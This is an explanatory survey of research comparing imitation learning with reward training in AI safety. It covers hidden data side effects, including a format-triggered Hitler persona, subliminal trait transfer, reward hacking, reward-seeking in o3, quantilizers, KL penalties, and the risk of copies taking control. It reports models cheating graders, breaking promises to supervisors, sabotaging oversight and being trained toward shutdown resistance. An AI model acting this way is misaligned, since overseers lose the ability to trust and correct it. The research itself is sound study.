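Somebody who reads the training data can recognise insecure code and bad medical advice as bad, but can't always spot data that will make a model behave strangely. In late 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

In another of their experiments, 90 training examples had answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. The questions in these examples asked for an unusual answer format, and the other 3,000 examples were ordinary. The model acted normally unless a question asked for that format. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training, the model responded to requests for the format by giving its name as Hitler 31% of the time and giving misaligned answers 11% of the time.

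None of the 90 answers is harmful by itself; many people like Wagner, for example. Together, the answers describe one man, and a good Bayesian learner would also identify him. The imitator has identified its demonstrator correctly here, but nobody wanted it to imitate that man.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for small datasets that look ordinary but teach a model an unrelated behaviour. Researchers had previously found only a few dozen. The program looked for datasets of about 150 examples that teach one of eight such behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. It fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each candidate and kept the 6,575 that produced the behaviour, though some of these look much less ordinary than others. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but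 the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies.

The side effects depend mostly on the data rather than on the model, since 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested. They are also hard to foresee. When machine learning researchers read a sample of the datasets and named a behaviour each would produce, they were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets produced several of the eight behaviours. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

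We can't infer from these numbers how often ordinary data has side effects, because the program was searching for data that did. Many of the effects were also small, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained the model again. But the problem does occur outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that turned out to have made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest when Anthropic used it in training.

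### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case in which nobody could spot the problem by reading the examples. They called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
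3. Throw out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on what is left.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model says "cat" more often than before, although its training data never mentioned an animal. Other traits, including misalignment, can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

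Cloud and colleagues' explanation relied on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Loving cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. Training the student on those numbers moves its parameters in roughly the same direction as the teacher's, so the student comes to love cats too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found most of the signal in a few places where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens.

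Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile and attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. A student that originally named the wolf 8.9% of the time did so 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without them.

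Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Their models were much smaller, mostly 160 million parameters, and they still found the effect when they trained the whole model. The effect also passed between models with different starting parameters, training data and architectures, though far more weakly. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

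How the numbers carry the trait is also unsettled. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with independent random draws that kept only how often each number appeared, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% remained in another.

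This hardly affects an imitator that copies people, because no person shares a language model's starting parameters, but it matters a great deal when one model learns from another, which is now a common way to train language models. Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitators doesn't cover a model trained this way, and a developer can't fix the problem just by removing every bad example from the teacher's output.

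### Training on reward

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model more than its developers intend. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't want, such as making a program pass its tests without doing its job. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments became misaligned in other situations too.

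They could largely prevent this with *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed. This works much like the control with requested insecure code, because cheating is weak evidence about the character of whoever does it if the instructions permit it. It also has a similar weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation prompts in supervised fine-tuning, the misalignment often returned when a later prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, sometimes even when the later prompt gave the opposite instruction.

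*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced Anthropic's main result in a simple environment that anyone can use, with four or five training runs per condition. Reward hacking increased misalignment, and both inoculation and closing the loopholes reduced it. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on documents meant to have the same effect as inoculation did not help. But reward hacking does not always lead to broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found none when they studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, though they did find more deception and sabotage of oversight.

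#### Does the model want the reward?

A model that cheats on tests might be pursuing its score, or it might only have picked up a habit that training rewarded. Turner and Pope objected to the reward-tampering argument because training may produce only the habit. Watching a model during training can't show which kind it is, because both kinds do whatever scores well.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for capability, with no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy from each stage on invented documents stating that the *grader* (the automatic process that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents stating the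 reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copies from late in training did what they believed the grader would reward, even though the leadership wanted the opposite, and their written reasoning often made that choice explicit. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences also tended to gain influence during training, though the amount varied by test. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader, the results stayed flat or changed relatively little.

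This is close to Shah's test for a goal, since knowing what the late copy thinks the grader wants lets us predict what it will do in a new situation. The result therefore weakens Turner and Pope's objection on these tasks. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary between kinds of task, so the result doesn't show that o3 is a general reward maximiser like AIXI. The test also doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, as in deceptive alignment.

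The effect was even larger in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Reversing the documents moved its behaviour towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points. In a version trained to hack rewards, the shift was 86 points.

#### Why varied training might make it worse

Training can reward a trick that works on one kind of task, or a general policy of working out what the grader wants. Suppose a model earns 10,000 rewards in training, spread evenly across the kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick for one kind can earn 1,000 of those rewards, but with 1,000 kinds it can earn only ten. The general policy could earn rewards on every task in both cases, so more varied tasks give it an advantage over the tricks.

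The essay *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is, the more variety is needed, and the boundary between training that makes it dominant and training that doesn't is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The model doesn't show where today's training lies relative to that boundary. Højmark and colleagues consider the amount of training instead. They expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover reward-seeking and rely on it, because pursuing the grader's approval scores well in so many environments.

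Variety helps an imitator in a more straightforward way. If the employee answers 1,000 kinds of email, training will favour a short program that captures how she thinks over 1,000 separate habits, and the assistant will learn to act more like her. In both designs, variety favours the most general explanation of the behaviour being trained. For the imitator, that explanation is how the demonstrator thinks, whatever she is like. For the reward-trained model, it may be what the grader scores highly.

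A model can find flaws in a grader even when they aren't obvious. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models in four games, each with a loophole, such as a way to tamper with the reward or grade their own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, although nobody had told them to.

### Which training carries over better to new situations?

Many researchers summarise the comparison with a phrase from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. Several results support it:

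- For a robot controlled by a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning succeeded in about 75% of unfamiliar situations, against 55% for supervised fine-tuning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the training and got similar results. The gap in familiar situations was almost as large, at 94% against 78%.
- On tasks that combine familiar parts in new ways, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that supervised models tend to copy the combinations they saw most often in training, while reinforcement learning avoids this.
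- *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on one task in six different ways and tested it on a wider set. The three recipes that included supervised fine-tuning left it worse than before any training, and the three that used only reinforcement learning left it better.

The last of these results is less damning than it sounds. Many of the supervised models' low scores came from gibberish, which they produced because they had learned one reply format and couldn't write in the others that the tests required. This formatting failure is real, but it isn't a sign that they had learned the wrong rule.

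*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that many comparisons were unfair to imitation because they used short training runs, examples of uneven quality or weak models. Many also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is a different question from whether it gained new ones.

The choice of examples seems to explain part of the gap. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose that reinforcement learning generalises better because it learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty. They used supervised fine-tuning to train models that handle both images and text on examples selected by difficulty, and these models did better in unfamiliar situations than models trained by reinforcement learning.

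Another part may come from training on the model's own output, which reinforcement learning does and ordinary imitation doesn't. Dubiński and colleagues tested this without a reward by fine-tuning GPT-4.1, under an inoculation prompt, on false answers to trivia questions. When that prompt appeared again after training, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if a different model had written the false answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. DAgger gave imitators a similar benefit by having the demonstrator show what to do in situations the imitator had reached.

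Imitation therefore generalises worse in many experiments, but the gap is smaller than the slogan implies, and better examples can sometimes close it. These comparisons measure only how often the model succeeds at its task. If reinforcement learning makes skills generalise better to new situations, it may do the same for a wrong aim, and the late copies of o3 suggest that it sometimes does.

### Where the two kinds of failure overlap

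Most of the imitation failures come from copying the wrong pattern. The model takes on the persona of a villain, a Victorian or a cat lover, whether or not it gains anything by doing so. Most of the reward failures come from pursuing the score, so they change when the model's beliefs about the score change.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only scores, with no examples of bad behaviour, yet it still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. Reward had apparently brought out the same kind of persona that bad examples do. The misalignment that Anthropic found after reward hacking may have a similar cause, since a model that keeps cheating fills its own training data with examples of cheating.

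The models themselves were also trained with a mix of the two methods. GPT-4o was trained on human ratings before anyone fine-tuned it on insecure code, so the experiment shows what imitation does to a model shaped partly by reward. In the o3 experiment, the researchers changed what a reward-trained model believed by training it to imitate invented documents. The harmful examples usually came from language models too. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

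Tang and colleagues did experiment on models that had learned only by predicting text, but those models are far too small to hold a sensible conversation, let alone outdo a person. Nobody has run these tests on a pure imitator with superhuman ability. Human text contains few demonstrations of such ability, so developers who want it generally also train with reward, which means the result is no longer a pure imitator. The experiments therefore can't confirm or refute Cohen and Hutter's claim that a very advanced imitator would probably be safe, but they do show that a much weaker imitator can copy a character its developers never chose.

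## Can an imitator do more than the people it copies?

People want AI to do work that they can't do themselves, or can't do fast enough. If an imitator can never do more than its demonstrator, developers who want more will build other kinds of AI, and the imitator's safety won't protect anyone from those systems.

### Faster copies, and more of them

Michael Cohen proposed the most direct way past this limit in a 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*. Developers would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and other files, and record what they type in response. They would train an imitator until it predicts these people well, then freeze it and run it. The copies could think much faster than people, and there could be very many of them. Cohen asked whether enough copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

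A copy of the employee that runs 100 times faster than she does can do 40 years of work in about five months, and a thousand such copies can do 40,000 years of work in the same time. Running many copies helps most when the work divides up easily and somebody can recognise a good answer. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of the thousand succeeds is 99.996%. But if the employee fails because she lacks an idea that the solution needs, all her copies lack it too. Faster copies also still have to wait for other people, such as a client who takes a week to reply.

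In the discussion, Cohen was "pretty sure" only that seven billion copies, roughly one to monitor each person on Earth, would be enough to keep the world safe, but thought further argument might lower that number to 1,000.

### Dividing a problem among copies

Paul Christiano's *amplification* tries to turn many copies into one more capable system:

1. Train an imitator on the employee's work.
2. Give her several copies of it as assistants. She splits a large task into pieces, hands them out and combines the results.
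3. Train a new imitator on what she does with this help.
4. Repeat, using copies of the new imitator as the assistants.

Suppose the first imitator can do a task that takes the employee an hour, and she always splits tasks into ten parts. The next three imitators can do 10, 100 and 1,000 hours' work respectively, even though she only divides tasks and combines the answers.

If a task is split into 1,000 pieces, each with a 99% chance of being right, and one mistake spoils the result, the whole task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. So she has to split tasks in a way that lets her catch mistakes. Some tasks may be impossible to split, and others may be possible to split only for someone who already understands them.

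Cohen objected instead that once the employee spends her days managing assistants, she no longer provides examples of smaller jobs, such as making a good spreadsheet, so the imitator stops improving at them. Cohen would rather let the copies organise themselves as a flexible staff, and call in a real person whenever the imitator predicts it would learn a lot from watching them.

Amplification also changes the demonstrator. After one round, the imitator is copying a person and a group of machines working together, so the fact that no human has ever taken over the world is weaker evidence that the imitator won't.

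### A crowd of chess players

An imitator of many people might outperform each of them without any organisation. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word to describe a model that outperforms every expert who supplied its data.

They first prove that exact imitation can't achieve this if every expert is equally likely to supply the answer in any given situation. The model's probabilities are then the average of the experts', so its expected reward is the average of their expected rewards. If three employees keep 50%, 60% and 70% of the clients who complain, a perfect imitator of all three keeps 60%.

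Lowering the model's *temperature*, which controls how strongly it favours its most likely outputs, gets round this. In language models, a temperature of T usually turns each probability p into p^(1/T), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose each expert picks the best chess move 60% of the time and each of four worse moves 10% of the time.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move | Chance of 40 best moves in a row |
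|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact imitation) | 60% | 1 in 750 million |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 88% |

At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the experts' most common move, as if they had voted on it. In a vote among 101 such players, the best move would get more than half the votes about 98% of the time, and it would almost always get the most votes.

The vote works because the experts' errors are scattered. Suppose instead that all the experts find the best move in 60% of positions and all make the same mistake in each of the other 40%. Each expert is still right 60% of the time, but the model now does no better than that at any temperature.

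To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on the moves of chess games from Lichess, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its most probable move, the first two played at about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 is expected to score about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, probably those where weak players make game-losing blunders.

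The third model did not outperform the players it copied, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. Averaging therefore produced middling play from weak players, but nothing in these results suggests that it would produce play much better than grandmasters' from grandmasters.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the limits of voting in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They used invented facts, which the model couldn't have learned elsewhere, and simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on what these experts wrote got over 80% of the facts right at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 it was only about as accurate as the individual experts.

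Abreu and colleagues point out that people often have the same misconceptions, but a model can still do better than any one of them if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a tax adviser and a courier are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% on the other's, so each is right 60% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text about their own subject, an exact imitator is right 0.8 · 90% + 0.2 · 30% = 78% of the time, without any change to the sampling temperature.

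They also describe how a model can answer a question that none of its sources could. For example, one person knows which town a company is based in, and another knows which river runs through that town. A learner that prefers simple explanations may store the two facts separately and combine them, much as Ortega's agent reuses a schema. In all of these cases, the model starts from knowledge that somebody in the data already has.

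Lowering the temperature also affects safety. The employee offered a phone call 70% of the time, a discount 28% of the time and a false deadline 2% of the time. Her imitator would be more honest at a temperature of 0.5, because squaring and rescaling these probabilities cuts the false deadline's share to 0.07%. But a lower temperature also makes common failings more frequent. If she blames the courier for most of the firm's own delays, a model at a temperature near zero does so every time. The bounds on how far an imitator departs from its demonstrator don't cover a model at a lowered temperature, because it no longer chooses actions with her probabilities.

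### Would an imitator learn as a person does?

An employee who joins a firm knowing nothing about tax may be its tax expert ten years later. Her first year of email records only a little of that learning. To match her later expertise, an imitator trained on those emails would have to predict what she learned after that year.

In 2025, Wyeth, a doctoral student whom Hutter co-supervises, proposed a plan that relied on the safety of imitators. The main dispute was over whether an imitator can do more than the people it copies. A critic replied that pure imitation would sacrifice too much ability, because a model trained only to copy a person doesn't keep learning without a teacher the way the person does.

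As a test, the critic proposed training AlphaZero by self-play until it reached a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and saving its games and intermediate versions. The critic would then train an ordinary language-model network on this record of improvement, freeze the network, and ask it to continue the process until it played at 3500. Copying AlphaZero at 2500 is easy, but the critic was certain that the frozen network would not reach 3500. AlphaZero improves by searching through positions and adjusting its parameters over millions of games, and the network would have to reproduce all of that without adjusting its own parameters.

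Another participant thought this underrated language models. A model could write out a Go board with an estimate of each move's value, work through the most likely replies, correct the estimates and learn from the corrected board. The critic didn't object to this, but pointed out that whatever process then changed the model's parameters might also change its behaviour. For example, a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, and then trains to get a higher score, will soon stop being kind to the ghosts. A model improved this way would no longer be a pure imitator, so an argument that imitators are safe wouldn't cover it.

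Wyeth agreed that a frozen network of today's kind would fail the test, but expected better imitation methods to pass it if they could also play about as many games as AlphaZero does. Wyeth reasoned that nobody will build a generally competent AI without first working out how to make it learn efficiently on the job, and that whoever does so will also be able to build an imitator that learns as its demonstrator learns. Wyeth granted that this isn't guaranteed, since the solution might not transfer to pure imitation, or AI might start improving itself before anybody had adapted the solution to imitation.

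The two sides agree about the ideal case. A universal imitator considers every program, including one that learns about tax the way the employee does, and the critic accepted that such an imitator would predict her growth. They disagree about networks that people can build. The critic later gave the example of a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed. The critic thought that this model, if given textbooks on the subject, could not develop it further, because a frozen model reads the textbooks afresh for every word it writes and has only a fixed number of steps in which to make sense of them. Others replied that the model could write itself explanations and build on them, and that reward training could teach it to write useful ones. One added that the limit on steps comes from the transformer design and would apply however the model was trained.

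Nobody in the discussion could point to an experiment that settled the question. One participant cited a network that had learned from the records of a reinforcement learner and then improved faster than its teacher, but conceded that the published graph didn't show it ending up better than the teacher. A clean test would end the records while the teacher was still improving and check whether the imitator improved beyond the level they had reached. If it did, that would cast serious doubt on the critic's claim.

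### What does reward training add?

AlphaZero shows that reward can produce superhuman ability without imitation. Language models start by imitating people, so it is harder to say how much of their ability comes from reward.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They let each model try every problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when allowed many, up to hundreds. In an invented example of how this can happen, half of the problems are easy and half are hard.

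| | Success per attempt, easy | Success per attempt, hard | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and can make it lose rarer ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers did extend what it could solve.

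Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the reward-trained model kept its lead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model by reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had.

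The reply from longer training seems the more important, because it suggests that Yue and colleagues' result depends on how much reward training a model gets. The idea that the solutions were already there is also less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the original model gets each step right half the time. It would need about 10³⁰ attempts on average to complete the proof. If reward training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. Reward training may only have made existing steps more likely, but nobody could have got the proof from the original model in practice.

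### Human flaws at scale

Even if imitation leads to superhuman work, an imitator still inherits its demonstrator's faults, and running many copies of it can make those faults matter more. If an order to commit fraud needs ten people's consent, and each would independently agree 1% of the time, the chance that all ten agree is one in 10²⁰. With ten copies that reason identically, the chance rises to one in a hundred. Firms and governments rely on differences between people to prevent this kind of unanimous failure, and a workforce of copies would lose that protection.

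Copies would also face situations that no demonstrator has faced. A copy might work out that it is a copy, or find itself managing thousands of others. One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* asked whether such managers might panic or develop ambitions to reshape the world. Cohen replied by asking what the real people would do if called in at that moment, and didn't expect well-adjusted people to kill everyone, however strange things became. Cohen also argued that a small error in copying human values is much less dangerous than a small error in a reward, because modeling a person as indifferent to human life would take an extreme error.

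That seems right for one copy, but not for seven billion copies that could together control the world. Cohen thought the owners could keep the copies in check, because the owners would control everything the copies saw and could reward them using almost no resources, and called this arrangement "a dictator's dream". The commenter doubted that anyone has found a robust way to maintain such power, and worried about how having it would affect the people in charge.

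Wyeth's later plan, *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), faces the same difficulty. It aims for an imitator so accurate that it is in effect a digital copy of a particular person, and the copy would have every reason to look after the original. Commenters objected that some people, including some powerful ones, would be dangerous to copy, and that a copy living much faster than its original would soon want different things. Wyeth suggests copying more than ten people at first and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could restrain the rest, as happens now.

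#### Who gets there first?

None of this helps if somebody builds a dangerous goal-driven agent before the imitators are ready. Cohen argued for optimism because both designs have to understand people. If an imitator needs h steps of experience to predict people well, a goal-driven agent needs those h steps plus more to learn how to take over the world. A team building imitators should therefore finish first if it is equally well funded.

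The commenter thought the agent could manage with much less than h, because it needs to know only that people will oppose it, while a safe imitator has to get their values right. The imitator also has to model human quirks that are irrelevant to the task, whereas a goal-driven agent models only what it needs. Cohen conceded the commenter's last point, that the agent's builders could meanwhile sell its services for jobs that don't require understanding people and spend the money on more computers.

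Even if imitators came first, they might not stay ahead. A commenter on Wyeth's plan imagined one company that runs only copies of people and another that designs minds from scratch that can hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven. Wyeth replied that governments could ban reckless designs, or that the copies might learn to improve themselves without losing their values.

Wyeth calls the ability that developers give up for safety an *alignment tax*. Many buyers might pay ten times as much to run a copy of a trusted person as to run an equally able goal-driven system, but Wyeth guesses that the gap is worse than any fixed multiple, because human brains are inefficient and aren't built to improve themselves quickly. The plan therefore works best if governments pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research, which would give the copies time to do safety research at perhaps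 100 times human speed.

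## What happens when reward is added to imitation

Developers who want a more capable agent than imitation produces can let it pursue reward while keeping it close to behaviour they already trust. How well this works depends on what "close" means and where the trusted behaviour comes from.

### Picking from the demonstrator's best actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It ranks the actions a demonstrator might take by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often the demonstrator would take it. The email assistant would behave as follows:

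| q | Phone call | Discount | False deadline | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 70% | 28% | 2% | €4,180 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 56% | 4% | €4,360 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 20% | €4,800 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | €6,000 |

A quantilizer only discards actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the demonstrator. With q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times. This doesn't protect against the false deadline, which the employee sends 2% of the time, but it helps with much rarer actions. If she would send the client database to a competitor once in a billion emails, the assistant will send it at most once in ten million.

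The same limit applies to expected harm of any kind, including kinds that nobody thought to measure. If the employee's mistakes cost an average of €2 per email, a 0.01-quantilizer's mistakes cost at most €200 per email on average. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A maximiser searches the heap for the apple that scores highest, and may end up choosing the rotten one.

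A quantilizer is easy to approximate with a language model. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing N answers from a model that has had no reward training and keeping the one that scores best. The chance that a given answer appears among 100 draws is at most 100 times its chance in a single draw, so the limit still holds. With 100 draws, the email assistant would send the false deadline 87% of the time.

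The limit is much weaker for repeated decisions, where MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly. If the assistant quantilizes each email separately with q = 0.01, a fraud that takes three particular emails could become a million (100³) times as likely. Keeping the limit at 100 over ten emails would require q = 0.63 for each, which is close to plain imitation. The assistant could instead quantilize over whole courses of action, but that requires knowing how likely the employee is to follow each one. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions, assuming that costs are independent.

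The guarantee also assumes that anything the reward leaves out is harmful. Suppose phone calls build goodwill that the revenue figures don't capture. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never phones anybody, so it loses all that goodwill. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the missing part of the reward can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

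Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot is meant to hop forward but is rewarded for leaning forward. In another, a pinball player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Agents that simply maximised the reward exploited the flaw in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. But a quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, even though one of these, pinball, was the only task where the guarantee applied. Keeping only the best demonstrations leaves little to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

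*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, expresses doubt that optimising less strongly will be worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere. It presents training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon as more promising.

### A penalty for leaving the base policy

Developers of language models usually limit reward training with a KL penalty. They start from a *base policy*, a trusted model that only predicts, and train a new policy π to maximise

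expected reward of π − β · D(π‖base),

where β sets the price of departing from the base policy. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to

base(a) · exp( reward(a) / β ).

Suppose the base policy is the employee's probabilities, the reward is revenue and β is €1,000. The assistant sends the false deadline 11% of the time, compared with her 2%. If β falls to €250, it sends the false deadline 96% of the time.

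The penalty uses the direction of the KL divergence that becomes infinite if the agent ever does something the base policy never would, so no reward can outweigh it. A rare action can still become far more common than a quantilizer would allow. A 0.01-quantilizer's divergence from its base policy is at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). But a policy that takes a one-in-a-billion action 20% of the time has a divergence of only 3.6 nats, even though it makes that action 200 million times as likely.

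Rare actions matter most when the reward contains rare but enormous errors. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a score of one million to a garbled reply that the base policy would write once in a trillion emails. An assistant that writes it once in 100,000 emails raises its average score by 10, while its KL divergence from the base policy grows by only 0.00015 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge ones are not exponentially rare, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while staying close to the base policy and being no more useful than it is. They tested two open reward models and found scores that mostly resembled a bell curve, which suggests that today's reward models don't have this problem. They add that capping the reward prevents the failure.

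### Why an imitator is a weak anchor

Capping the reward doesn't help with a second problem, which comes from the base policy. Developers want to keep the agent close to a trusted employee, but they only have a model that imitates her. Training the imitator makes D(employee‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps D(agent‖imitator) small, but neither limits D(agent‖employee). If the imitator has learned a rare action that the employee would never take, the agent can copy it without any penalty.

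Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, proved that for a universal imitator the gap can be large enough to make the penalty nearly useless. Hutter and Stuart Russell were the other two researchers, and the paper appeared at a conference in 2025. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the arrival of the firm's first email in Welsh.
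2. Take any program the imitator uses to predict the employee. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event, and afterwards predicts whatever actions bring in nearly the maximum reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight. Until the event happens the two make identical predictions, so no amount of her email can change that ratio.
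4. When the first Welsh email arrives, programs of the second kind therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. An agent that now maximises reward is doing something the imitator considered possible, and its total divergence for the rest of its life is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

The number Δ has four parts:

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its argument, U is the reward function, and E is the event. The third term describes the product of v, the level of reward the agent aims for, and ξ, the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through plans. None of these terms depends on how much longer the agent will run.

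Suppose Δ is 100 bits, or 69 nats, and the assistant has 1,000 emails left to answer. If the base policy were the employee herself, sending the false deadline every time would add ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, of KL divergence per email, for a total of 3,900 nats. With her universal imitator as the base policy, the total after the Welsh email is at most 69 nats, however many emails follow.

With β at €1,000, those 69 nats incur a one-time penalty of €69,000. False deadlines bring in €1,820 more per email than the employee's average, so the assistant recovers the penalty within 40 emails. If the employee were the base policy, lying every time would incur a penalty of €3,900 per email, which is more than the €1,820 it gains.

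The imitator isn't dangerous when it acts alone here, because the probability that it would follow one of these reward-maximising programs could be as low as 2^(−100), or about one in 10³⁰. The reward-trained agent searches for actions that score well, so it finds what these programs would do and does it every time. An agent can therefore be dangerous even if the imitator it uses as its base policy is safe.

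More examples hardly help, because the agent can copy the imitator without penalty until something simple and new happens. Such an event is always still to come, even if it is just the arrival of the ten-millionth email. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They conclude that developers should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation when they build a base policy for a goal-driven agent.

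Other measures of distance can be worse. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. An assistant allowed a distance of 0.1 from the employee would move ten percentage points of probability from phone calls to the false deadline, even if she had never sent one.

### The teacher who said nothing

The theorem is about an imitator that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, a model without reward training, to write conversations between a teacher and a student. A reward-trained agent took over the teacher's lines, with the original Mixtral as its base policy. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

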